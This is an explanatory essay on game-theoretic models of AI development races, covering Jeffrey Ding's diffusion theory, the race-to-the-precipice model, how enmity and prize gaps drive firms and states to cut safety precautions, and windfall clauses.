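# The value of winning in AI race models and the incentive to cut safety

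## What do AI race models assume, and what does the diffusion view dispute?

In an AI race, several companies or countries each try to build the most advanced AI system first. Precautions such as testing, monitoring and security take time, so a competitor that skips some of them may finish sooner. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built mathematical models of these races. In most of these models, competitors spend less effort on safety as finishing first becomes worth more relative to finishing second.

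Political scientists disagree about how much a country gains by finishing first. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, argues that countries gain from a major new technology mainly by using it widely, and that which of them had it first matters much less. If Ding is right, being first in AI is worth less to a country than the talk of a race suggests. Whether we should then expect the country to take more care depends on the models' assumptions as well as on whether Ding has the history right.

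### A race as a game

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which several parties each make a choice and each party's result depends on all their choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one party. If chance plays a part, the payoff is an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

In a simple example, two equally able competitors can each be careful or hasty. A careful competitor's AI never causes a disaster, while a hasty competitor's AI causes one a fifth of the time. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, it always finishes first. Only the first AI finished affects the outcome. Winning without a disaster is worth 100, losing without one is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

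If both are careful, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, so each expects 60. If only one is hasty, it is certain to win the race, but there is a one-in-five chance that both end up with nothing, so the hasty one expects 80 and the careful one 16. If both are hasty, each again has an even chance of winning, but the same one-in-five risk lowers the expected payoff from 60 to 48.

| A competitor's own payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
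|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 60 | 16 |
| It is hasty | 80 | 48 |

Against a careful rival, a competitor gets 80 by rushing and 60 by being careful. Against a rival who rushes, it gets 48 by rushing and 16 by being careful. Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so both competitors rush and each gets 48, when both could have had 60. They also run a one-in-five risk of disaster. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

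A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. Two hasty competitors are in equilibrium because either one would drop from 48 to 16 by slowing down alone. If both are careful, either one could move from 60 to 80 by speeding up alone, so that is not an equilibrium. A promise to be careful does not help much by itself, because a competitor gains just as much by breaking it once the other side believes it.

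Both competitors know the exact risk and count their own losses from a disaster in full, so neither is reckless or misinformed. Each accepts a one-in-five chance of disaster because doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, and losing the race is a poor outcome.

### The parts of a race model

Race models differ a good deal in their mathematics, but they all have the same parts as this small example. Each has at least two competitors, which may be countries, companies or research teams. The competitors can differ in capability, meaning how fast each could build the AI if it took no precautions, and modellers make different assumptions about how much each competitor knows about the others' capability.

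Each competitor trades speed against safety. Modellers usually let it choose any level of safety effort, *s*, from 0 (no precaution) to 1 (full precaution). In the simplest models, *s* is also the chance that the competitor's AI causes no disaster, so the careful competitor above has an *s* of 1 and the hasty one an *s* of 0.8. These models assume that taking care slows a competitor down. A competitor has no reason to skip a precaution that takes no time.

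A race model also has a rule that determines the winner. In the example, as in the race-to-the-precipice model of 2013, the fastest competitor always wins. Other models include luck, so a small lead only improves the odds of winning.

Finally, the modeller sets the payoffs for winning, for losing to a rival whose AI works safely, and for disaster. In the example, a disaster caused by the winner harms the loser just as much as the winner. A modeller can instead assume that only the careless competitor is harmed. The prize gap is the payoff for winning minus the payoff when a rival wins safely, which is 80 in the example.

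That 80 depends on a figure of 20, which nobody measured and which could as easily have been 50 or 90. Ding tries to answer the historical and economic question of what a country gets when a rival reaches the new technology first.

### Two accounts of how technology makes countries powerful

Ding's answer starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology. Economic historians use the term for a technology that people keep improving over a long period, that has uses in nearly every industry, and that brings its benefits only when each industry develops further inventions to go with it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In an interview for *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), from the US research organisation EIG, Ding contrasted these with electric vehicles, which are important but have a single use, transport. Although AI will change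 how firms make electric vehicles, they will do little to change AI.

On a 2025 podcast from the European think tank ECIPE, Ding defined diffusion as the spread of a technology across a population of users. For a general-purpose technology, the potential users are nearly all the sectors of an economy.

Most writers on the rise of great powers have focused on the industries where a new technology first appears. Ding calls this the leading-sector account, and an IMF magazine review of Ding's book (2024) names the historian Paul Kennedy among those who popularized it. On this account, a country rises by getting ahead in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the early 19th century or chemicals in the late 19th. Its firms dominate the market while the industry is young and collect monopoly profits, and the country's economic lead grows out of theirs. Because the gains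 arrive early and go to the leader, this kind of contest really is a race.

In Ding's account, the gains are spread over the whole economy. A country that adopts a general-purpose technology in more industries than its rivals, and sooner, has faster productivity growth for many years and ends up with the stronger economy. This takes a long time because people have to reorganize their work around the technology. When electricity first reached factories, owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric drive but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own electric power and changed the factory's layout. Similar changes had to happen in one industry after another. In "Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers", an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Ding said that past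 advances of this size often took four or five decades to have their full effect.

The two accounts also lead to different advice. A government that believes in leading sectors will pay for top scientists and advanced research, and will try to stop its best technology from leaking abroad. One that believes in diffusion will train many ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to particular trades, and will build links between universities and firms. Ding calls the education and training systems that do this "GPT skill infrastructure", where GPT stands for general-purpose technology.

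### The evidence from three industrial revolutions

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, 2024) compares the two accounts in three historical cases. Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, is usually credited to cotton and great inventors. *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), a favourable review from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the timing is a problem for this account, because productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Ding puts more weight on iron. Cort's puddling process, developed in Britain in the late 1700s, made wrought iron cheap. Yet iron goods were not a large share of British exports and did not bring in large monopoly profits, as Ding explains in *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), an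 interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The growth came after about 1815, when cheap iron had led to precision machining and to iron machinery in many industries. France also produced major breakthroughs in this period, but Britain had a higher average level of technical literacy among the mechanics and machinists who put the new machines to work.

The American case bears most directly on the value of being first, because the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy between 1870 and 1914 while behind the scientific frontier. Its best chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. Britain, France and Germany all made very sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers used machine tools in more industries, making standard, interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles and much else. Ding traces their success to training. The Morrill Act created land-grant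 universities in every state to teach the mechanical arts, and by Ding's account the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred in a few decades. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory and left them poorly connected to industry.

In the third case, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components in the 1980s. By Ding's figures, Japan came within 5 to 10 percent of the American productivity level, then stalled in the 1990s. American businesses meanwhile adopted computers far more widely, including in services, where Japan lagged. Ding attributes this partly to how the two countries trained software engineers. Japan concentrated on centres of excellence at certain universities under a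 centrally run curriculum, while American universities set their own courses and drew on students from abroad.

Reviewers have taken the Japanese case as a strength of Ding's book. In the journal roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note that a country that dominates key industries early might also be the one that spreads technology best, which would make the two accounts hard to tell apart. Japan dominated key industries early but did not spread the technology widely, and it did not take the lead.

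Ding's historical evidence comes from only three cases, which he chose and interpreted himself. He therefore adds a statistical chapter that looks beyond the great powers to a larger set of countries and examines the relation between software engineering training and computer use. Daniel Drezner, whose review is otherwise critical, finds the quantitative and historical evidence against the leading-sector account persuasive. The chapter covers only the step from training to adoption, however. The evidence that adoption increases national power comes mainly from the case studies, although race modellers would most want quantitative evidence for that step.

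### Was Japan ever a contender?

Another reviewer in the roundtable, David Kang, objects that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, whatever it did with computers, because it had too few people. He puts the 1990s populations at 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States. On those figures, Japan would have needed about 2.7 times the American output per head to match the American economy.

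Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population, and that a measure of power should combine an economy's size with its efficiency. In the first half of the 1990s, Japanese output per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level, and total output reached 71 percent. The two figures presumably rely on different ways of converting yen into dollars, since half as many people each producing 85 percent as much would make about 43 percent of the American total.

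Kang's objection therefore still partly holds. Even if Japan had adopted computers widely, its economy would probably have stayed smaller than that of the United States, so its failure to take first place is weak evidence for either account. It is more useful to look at why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, but Ding's explanation is disputed there too. Kang blames a long refusal to carry out economic reforms, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part.

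Wei and Solingen object that, in all three cases, Ding's book identifies good training institutions by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that the institutions took different forms, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but answers that they all widened the supply of people with the relevant engineering skills. That is a fair reading of the past, though it makes it harder to predict which country's schools will prove to be the right ones. Drezner makes a similar point about the technologies themselves, since a theory of general-purpose technologies helps a government only if officials can spot such a technology early. Ding responds by pointing to patent research. For example, patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology ones.

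### What the theory covers

Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, not safety. It doesn't imply that a country that adopts AI widely will build it carefully, so drawing a conclusion about caution from it requires a race model. In the ChinaTalk interview Ding said "I'm most focused on economic power", explaining that a country can convert economic strength into military strength and prestige. Ding discusses safety in separate articles, with different explanations. A 2024 article examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and Russia but withheld the more complex kinds from China and Pakistan, and attributes much of the difference to the technology's complexity. A 2026 article, written with Dennis Li, attributes China's good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power partly to international industry associations, whose members all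 suffer when one firm has an accident.

Ding told Stanford HAI in January 2022 that if AI followed earlier general-purpose technologies, it might not affect national productivity noticeably for four decades. Others reply that AI is different because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. Ding called this a reasonable view in the EIG interview, but still expected slow adoption because firms would have to reorganise and people would have to deploy and monitor the systems. His reply concerns the whole economy and does not settle how far ahead a leading country could get in research or weapons while others were still reorganising. In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe partly address the question of weapons, arguing that general-purpose technologies also change armed forces slowly and broadly, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

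Players in a game act on the payoffs they think they face. Ding complains that leaders in Washington and Beijing both hold the leading-sector view. If they do, they will act as though finishing first were worth a great deal, even if Ding is right about the history.

### The payoff for coming second

Ding's argument affects only what a race model assumes a country receives when a rival wins without causing a disaster. It has no bearing on how likely a hasty competitor is to cause a disaster, who would suffer from one, or whether speed decides the winner. Ding told EIG that no one country will have the only frontier firms in a field as broad as AI or electricity, and that a country whose firms and universities stay open to foreign work can quickly adapt what others pioneer. The United States did so with European science in the 19th century and came out ahead.

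The runner-up does need access to the technology. In the roundtable, Ding criticises American policymakers as "fixated on preventing cutting-edge innovations from leaking to China". In a race model, such a policy is an attempt to limit the rival's payoff for coming second, and it gives the rival more reason to hurry.

Suppose the loser's payoff is 70 instead of the 20 in the example, because the loser can adopt most of what the winner built. If its rival is careful, a competitor now expects 85 from being careful and 80 from hurrying, so it is an equilibrium for both to be careful. If its rival hurries, it expects 68 from hurrying and 56 from being careful, so it is also an equilibrium for both to hurry.

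## How does the race-to-the-precipice model work?

In the careful-or-hasty example, the two competitors were equally able and could choose between only two levels of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, allows any number of competitors, who can differ in ability and choose any level of care. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later modellers have started from it.

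### The rules of the race

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety effort *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety effort of 1 scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.3 and a safety effort of 0, which scores 0.3.

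As in the earlier example, only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. The earlier example's payoffs of 100, 20 and 0 become 1, 0.2 and 0 on this scale, so *e* was 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

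In the model, enmity (*e*) is the prize gap, so a team can have high enmity without disliking anybody. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model, applies it to states, and gives two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may add so much to the winner's power that losing harms the loser's security. Being able to adopt a rival's technology lowers a country's *e*, even if the two countries dislike each other as much as before.

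The top of the capability range is µ. Full care always lowers a team's score by 1 point. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 points on average, so the more capable team can usually take full care and still win. If µ is 0.1, no two teams differ by more than 0.1, and a team can make up any gap by reducing its care by a tenth of the full amount. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. They also point out that the disaster need not end the world, as long as it wipes out every competitor's gains equally. A complete ban on the technology after a serious accident might do this.

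### If nobody knows who is ahead

A team's best choice depends on what it knows about capabilities, so Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases. In the simplest, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what people and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there.

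Since all the teams are in the same position, suppose they all choose the same safety effort *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by, say, 0.01, its score rises by 0.01, so it wins every race it would otherwise have lost by less than that. Every capability is equally likely, so the chance that the team's capability is less than 0.01 below the best rival's is 0.01/µ, whatever the rival's capability is. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by 1/µ for each unit of safety it gives up, regardless of the number of rivals.

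A team that turns a loss into a win raises its payoff from *(1 − e)s* to *s*, a gain of *es*. Each unit of safety it gives up therefore brings an expected gain of *es/µ*. But giving up safety also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster in the one in *n* races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 1/*n* per unit.

If the gain is larger than the loss, the team does better by cutting safety, and if the gain is smaller, it does better by adding safety. The gain and loss are equal when *es/µ = 1/n*, which gives *s = µ/(en)*. If *µ/(en)* is more than 1, every team takes full care.

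In the version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, teams might cut their precautions to the minimum. *Superintelligence 28*, from an online reading group on the book, explains why they would usually stop short of that. A team that spends nothing on safety would gain nothing by winning, so it would often accept a lower chance of winning to make the win worth more. In the formula, the gain from cutting safety is proportional to the safety level *s*, so it shrinks as safety falls.

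Take two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1. Each chooses a safety effort of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium by each lowering their safety a little in response to the others, and the example behaves this way if the teams take turns. Suppose both start with full care and expect a payoff of 0.5 each. One team's best reply is to lower its safety to about 0.82, which lets it win two races in three and raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival's best reply is then about 0.70. The next replies are about 0.62 and 0.57, and later ones approach 0.5, where each team expects a payoff of only 0.25, half its starting payoff.

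### If each team knows only its own capability

In the second case, a team can adjust its safety to its own capability, *x*, but has to guess about its rivals. If there are again two teams, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, *y*, then the rival scores *y*/2. A team with capability *x* and safety *s* scores *x − s*, so it wins whenever *y* is below *2(x − s)*. Since *y* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this happens with probability *2(x − s)*.

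The team's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its safety, or *2(x − s)s*. Since *x − s* and *s* always add up to *x*, their product is largest when they are equal, so the team's best choice is *s = x/2*. Setting safety at half of capability is the best reply to a rival that does the same, which makes it an equilibrium.

For any number of teams *n* and any enmity *e*, the gain from cutting safety equals the loss when *es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x*, where *x* is a team's capability, *s* is its level of safety, and *s′* is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line through zero, *s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)*, capped at 1, which is full care. Weak teams take the most risk because they would rarely win by being careful and so have little to lose.

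In the example, the more capable team always wins. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages half that, or 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 67%. The risk was 50% in the first case, when nobody knew anything. It is higher here because more capable teams take more care, which bunches the scores together. The two teams' scores now lie in a range half a point wide instead of 1 point, so the same cut in safety is twice as likely to turn a loss into a win.

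### If every team knows every capability

In the third case, only the two most capable teams matter. The leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must choose safety slightly below *s − Δ* to overtake it. The runner-up's expected payoff is then almost *s − Δ*, compared with *(1 − e)s* if it stays behind.

The runner-up does better by overtaking if *s − Δ > (1 − e)s*, or equivalently if *es > Δ*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *s = Δ/e*, but no further, without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If its lead *Δ* is at least *e*, it can take full care.

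Suppose that enmity is 0.8, as in the careful-or-hasty example, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety effort of 0.5, the runner-up would overtake, because it could get almost 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.1 by staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.25, the runner-up gets 0.05 whether it overtakes or stays behind. The model then needs a rule for tied scores, and *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student draft that borrows this race, gives a tie to the leader.

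Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, *e*. If the two teams' enmities differed, the leader's safety would be its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, and its own enmity would have no effect. If the leading country's government read Ding and decided that coming second would be fine, it would still have no reason to take more care. If it raised its safety effort above 0.25, a rival with a safety effort of 0.05 would win, and even a government that doesn't mind who wins would rather have the safer AI. The leader can take more care without losing only if the runner-up comes to think that second place is worth having.

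The model alone doesn't determine the runner-up's safety effort, because a losing team gets the same payoff whatever it chose. If the runner-up chose 0 instead of 0.05, the leader would have to drop from 0.25 to 0.2 to stay ahead, and that would also be an equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a single equilibrium by letting luck affect who wins. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches *Δ/e* and the runner-up's approaches *(1 − e)Δ/e*, which are 0.25 and 0.05 in the example.

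With *e* = 1 the runner-up gets nothing from losing, so it would overtake the leader for any chance of a safe win. The leader therefore sets its safety equal to its lead. The teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, which differ by 1/3 on average, so the average risk is 67%. That is the same average as when each team knows only its own capability, but here the risk is greatest when the teams' capabilities are close.

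| Capabilities of the two teams (µ = 1, *e* = 1) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 20% |
| Average over all possible races | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When the teams know both capabilities, a close race is very dangerous and a lopsided one is fairly safe.

### What Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded

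Armstrong and colleagues draw conclusions about µ, enmity, information and the number of teams. Their formulas give the following average risks for two teams with *e* = 1.

| Top of the capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

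Risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know. Near µ = 0, where ability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, because the technology largely determines it. They suggest directing research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions gains a team little time.

Nobody has measured µ, though, and the table shows that the risk depends heavily on it. Two countries that care as much as possible about winning could run almost any level of risk, depending on how much time the precautions take. The model is therefore more useful for predicting whether the risk rises or falls than for estimating its size.

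Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do more about enmity, by building trust between nations, agreeing on common aims, merging projects, and sharing technologies or discoveries. If Ding is right, some of this sharing happens without an agreement.

The most surprising conclusion of "Racing to the Precipice" is that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on enmity and µ. For *e* = 1, the paper describes the race as safer when teams know only their own, but its formulas give equal risks for µ up to 1 and differ only above that. When both µ and *e* are low, the race can be safer if every team knows everyone's capabilities.

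The table also shows that, at high µ, risk falls much faster when teams know only their own capabilities. Only weak teams then take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close, which is more likely. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in some situations and keep it secret in others, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of these two cases can reverse when luck plays a larger part.

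More teams usually mean more risk. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 83% if every team knows every team's capability. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and even then the separated teams would have to be kept from remembering each other's capabilities.

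In the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* (*AI & Society*, 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman write that their model points to ways of making AI development safer, "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the fastest team always wins. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, describes the result as a cliff when teams know one another's capabilities. By giving up a tiny bit more safety, the runner-up goes from certain defeat to certain victory, so no small increase in danger can deter it. The post also gives a more general rule: a team should move effort from safety to speed if the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of the value that it would lose if its rival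 won. When there are two teams and neither knows either team's capability, the rule gives the same answer as the 2013 formula. If luck also affects who wins, the chance of winning rises gradually, and a team gains less by cutting safety.

A commenter under the post doubted that such cliffs are common, arguing in part that a company can still capture a lot of value without being first to market. In the model, that corresponds to a low *e*, which makes the cliff lower but doesn't remove it as long as *e* is above zero and the fastest team is certain to win.

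The 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the team with the higher capability investment is sure to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call both assumptions unrealistic in a plain-language summary of their research. A team that is behind may also run dangerous tests. As evidence against the model, they point to the leading AI labs of the time, which regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research. This evidence is inconclusive because nobody knows how much the labs would have spent on safety without competition.

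Every team loses everything in a disaster, so each team takes its own loss fully into account. In one respect, this makes the teams more careful than real ones might be. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks instead at AI companies that each bear only part of the danger their own speed creates.

In the model, teams choose their safety effort once, but a real competitor can watch its rivals for years and slow down if they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. For some levels of danger, both racing and holding back are equilibria.

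The model assumes that every precaution takes time. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, questioned this in a reading group's comments on the chapter of *Superintelligence* that describes the race. He argued that customers might prefer companies that behave responsibly, and that AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful, so the better firms would invest in safety out of self-interest. Another member replied that effort should go where incentives are bad, not where they already help. That is a reasonable view of what to work on, but it doesn't answer Brundage's doubt about whether the model describes the real race.

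Each team is a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues mostly don't say who the teams are, while Bova and colleagues treat them as firms and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat them as states. The algebra is the same for firms and states, but the payoffs may be very different. A country could benefit from coming second if its industries adopt a rival's AI, even if its own company that lost the race goes bankrupt.

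## Is it the size of the prize that matters, or the gap between winning and losing?

The race-to-the-precipice model assigns every safe win a value of 1, whether the prize is worth a trillion dollars or a thousand. A bigger prize therefore affects safety in this model only if it changes *e*.

Suppose everything in the careful-or-hasty example becomes ten times as valuable, so winning is worth 1,000, losing 200, and a disaster still 0. Against a careful rival, a competitor expects 800 from rushing and 600 from being careful. Against a hasty one, it expects 480 from rushing and 160 from being careful. Each figure is ten times what it was, so rushing is better by the same proportion as before, and *e* is still 0.8.

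If the prize is ten times as valuable, a competitor gains ten times as much by overtaking a rival, but it also loses ten times as much for each bit of safety it gives up.

### The three payoffs behind enmity

A disaster could leave a country worse off than if nobody had built the AI at all. To allow for this, let winning be worth *V*, losing to a safe rival *V − G*, and a disaster *−D*, all compared with the competitor's position today. *G* is the prize gap. Adding *D* to all three payoffs changes no decision, because the competitor gets the same extra amount whatever happens. The payoffs become *V + D*, *V + D − G* and 0. Dividing them by *V + D* puts them on the model's scale, with 1 for winning, 0 for disaster and 1 − *G/(V + D)* for losing. Therefore

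*e = G/(V + D)*.

The bottom of the fraction is what a competitor loses if its own win turns into a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, the equilibrium safety effort changes from *µ/(en)* to *µ(V + D)/(nG)*. For two competitors and µ = 1, the new value is *(V + D)/(2G)*.

| Payoffs | Win | Lose | Disaster | *e* | Safety effort | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 38% |
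| Winning and losing both worth ten times as much | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Winning worth twice as much | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Loser gets nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Winner and loser both get 25 more | 125 | 45 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Disaster costs 25 | 100 | 20 | −25 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Disaster costs 25, winning and losing worth ten times as much | 1,000 | 200 | −25 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 36% |

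A larger gap lowers safety. If the winner's payoff doubles and the loser's stays at 20, the risk rises from 38% to 44%. People who say a bigger prize makes a race more dangerous are usually thinking of this case, and they are right about it. But when the loser gets nothing and a disaster is worth 0, *e* is already 1, so a larger prize can't raise it.

Benefits that both competitors enjoy reduce the incentive to cut safety. Suppose AI leads to new medicines that both countries can use, whichever of them built it. The gap between winning and losing is still 80, but a disaster would now destroy the medicines too, so each country has more to lose by cutting safety. An extra 25 for both sides lowers the risk of disaster from 38% to 22%. Making the disaster 25 worse for both sides has the same effect, because the payoff from disaster matters in the formula only relative to the payoff from winning.

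In the last row of the table, the prizes grow tenfold but the loss from a disaster doesn't, and the risk rises from 22% to 36%. This may be the most realistic case of a growing prize, because a disaster would destroy things people already have, and these don't become more valuable when forecasts of AI profits go up. As the prizes grow, this loss matters less by comparison, and *e* rises back towards 0.8, its value when a disaster causes no loss.

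Payoffs also measure how much a competitor values a result, which need not be proportional to money. If a company had no use for more than 500 billion dollars, raising the prizes for winning and losing from 100 and 20 billion to 1,000 and 200 billion would raise its payoffs only to 500 and 200, and its *e* would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. For a state, *e* might rise instead if a very powerful AI let the winner dominate the loser, because the loser's payoff would fall as the winner's rose.

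Later models also use relative payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives 1 to a safe winner and 1 − *W* to a loser, so the winner's advantage, *W*, is the same as *e*. In Gan's model, each AI company has a value that it keeps whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize. Companies' choices depend on the prize as a share of the whole industry's stakes, so doubling all the stakes changes nothing. With three companies and a prize three times the value of one company, the share is a half. In equilibrium, a company then accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard, the total danger over the race, by at least about 0.083. If the prize shrinks to the value of one company, the share falls to a quarter and the threshold to about 0.045, so companies slow down more readily.

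### When a larger disaster doesn't make competitors careful

In the formula, a larger loss *D* always makes competitors more careful. This assumes they can make their own AI safer. Suppose instead that any advanced AI has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it, and that each competitor loses 1,000 if a disaster happens. Winning is again worth 100 and losing 20. A competitor expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 if it builds the AI first and 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −184 if its rival does. Building first is better by 64, and that difference would be the same if the disaster loss were a million, because the competitor faces the same risk of disaster either way.

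*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a situation like this the "suicide region". In its model, firms decide when to invest in AI and when to deploy it, and for some settings they do both as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The paper concludes that even an existential catastrophe need not hold the firms back, contrary to the usual reasoning about nuclear deterrence. A cost that falls only on the firm responsible can deter it, because the firm avoids that cost by not building. In the example, a penalty of more than 320 for causing a disaster would be enough, since a fifth of 320 is 64. Nobody could collect a penalty after an existential disaster, but the paper argues that well-designed liability would still help, because firms that take care to avoid smaller accidents also reduce the risk of existential ones, which come from the same failures.

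Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms race even though the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) is negative. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago news article on the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

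A larger shared loss restrains competitors to the extent that precautions work. It gives them a reason to take precautions, but not to leave the race to someone who would run the same risk.

### Giving part of the prize away

A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly out of concern for fairness. Bova and colleagues then used the race-to-the-precipice model to work out its effect on safety.

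In this version, the winner pledges a share τ of its gains to good causes. How much a firm values the donation depends on a second kind of enmity, *e_wc*, which ranges from 0, where the firm values donated money as highly as money it keeps, to 1, where it considers the donation no better than a disaster.

The winner keeps 1 − τ and values the donated part at τ(1 − *e_wc*), which makes 1 − τ·*e_wc* in total. The loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − *e*), and it values the donation exactly as the winner does. Since the donation is worth the same to both, the gap between them is only (1 − τ)*e*. Dividing the gap by the winner's payoff, as in *G/(V + D)*, gives the effective enmity:

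*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·*e_wc*).

Suppose firms with an *e* of 0.8 pledge half of any windfall, so τ = 0.5. If *e_wc* is 0, the winner's payoff is still 1, the loser's rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and effective enmity halves to 0.4. If *e_wc* is 0.4, the winner's payoff is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.4. These are 0.8 times the payoffs in an ordinary race where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.5, and the common factor drops out, as it did with the tenfold prize. Enmity is multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which reduces it from 0.8 to 0.5.

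When both firms know that one is ahead by 0.2, the clause raises the leader's safety effort from 0.25 to 0.5 if firms value the donation fully, and to 0.4 if *e_wc* is 0.4.

The clause works only if firms care where the money goes. Suppose a firm values only its own profit, so that a rival's success, a donation and a disaster are all worth 0 to it. Both *e* and *e_wc* are then 1. If the firm pledges half its winnings, it gets 0.5 for winning and 0 for losing, and it behaves just as it would without the pledge. For the same reason, taxing half of the winner's profits would not make such a firm more careful. Its behaviour would change only if some of the money went to the losing firms. The spread of a technology to other countries also shares out the prize, without any contract.

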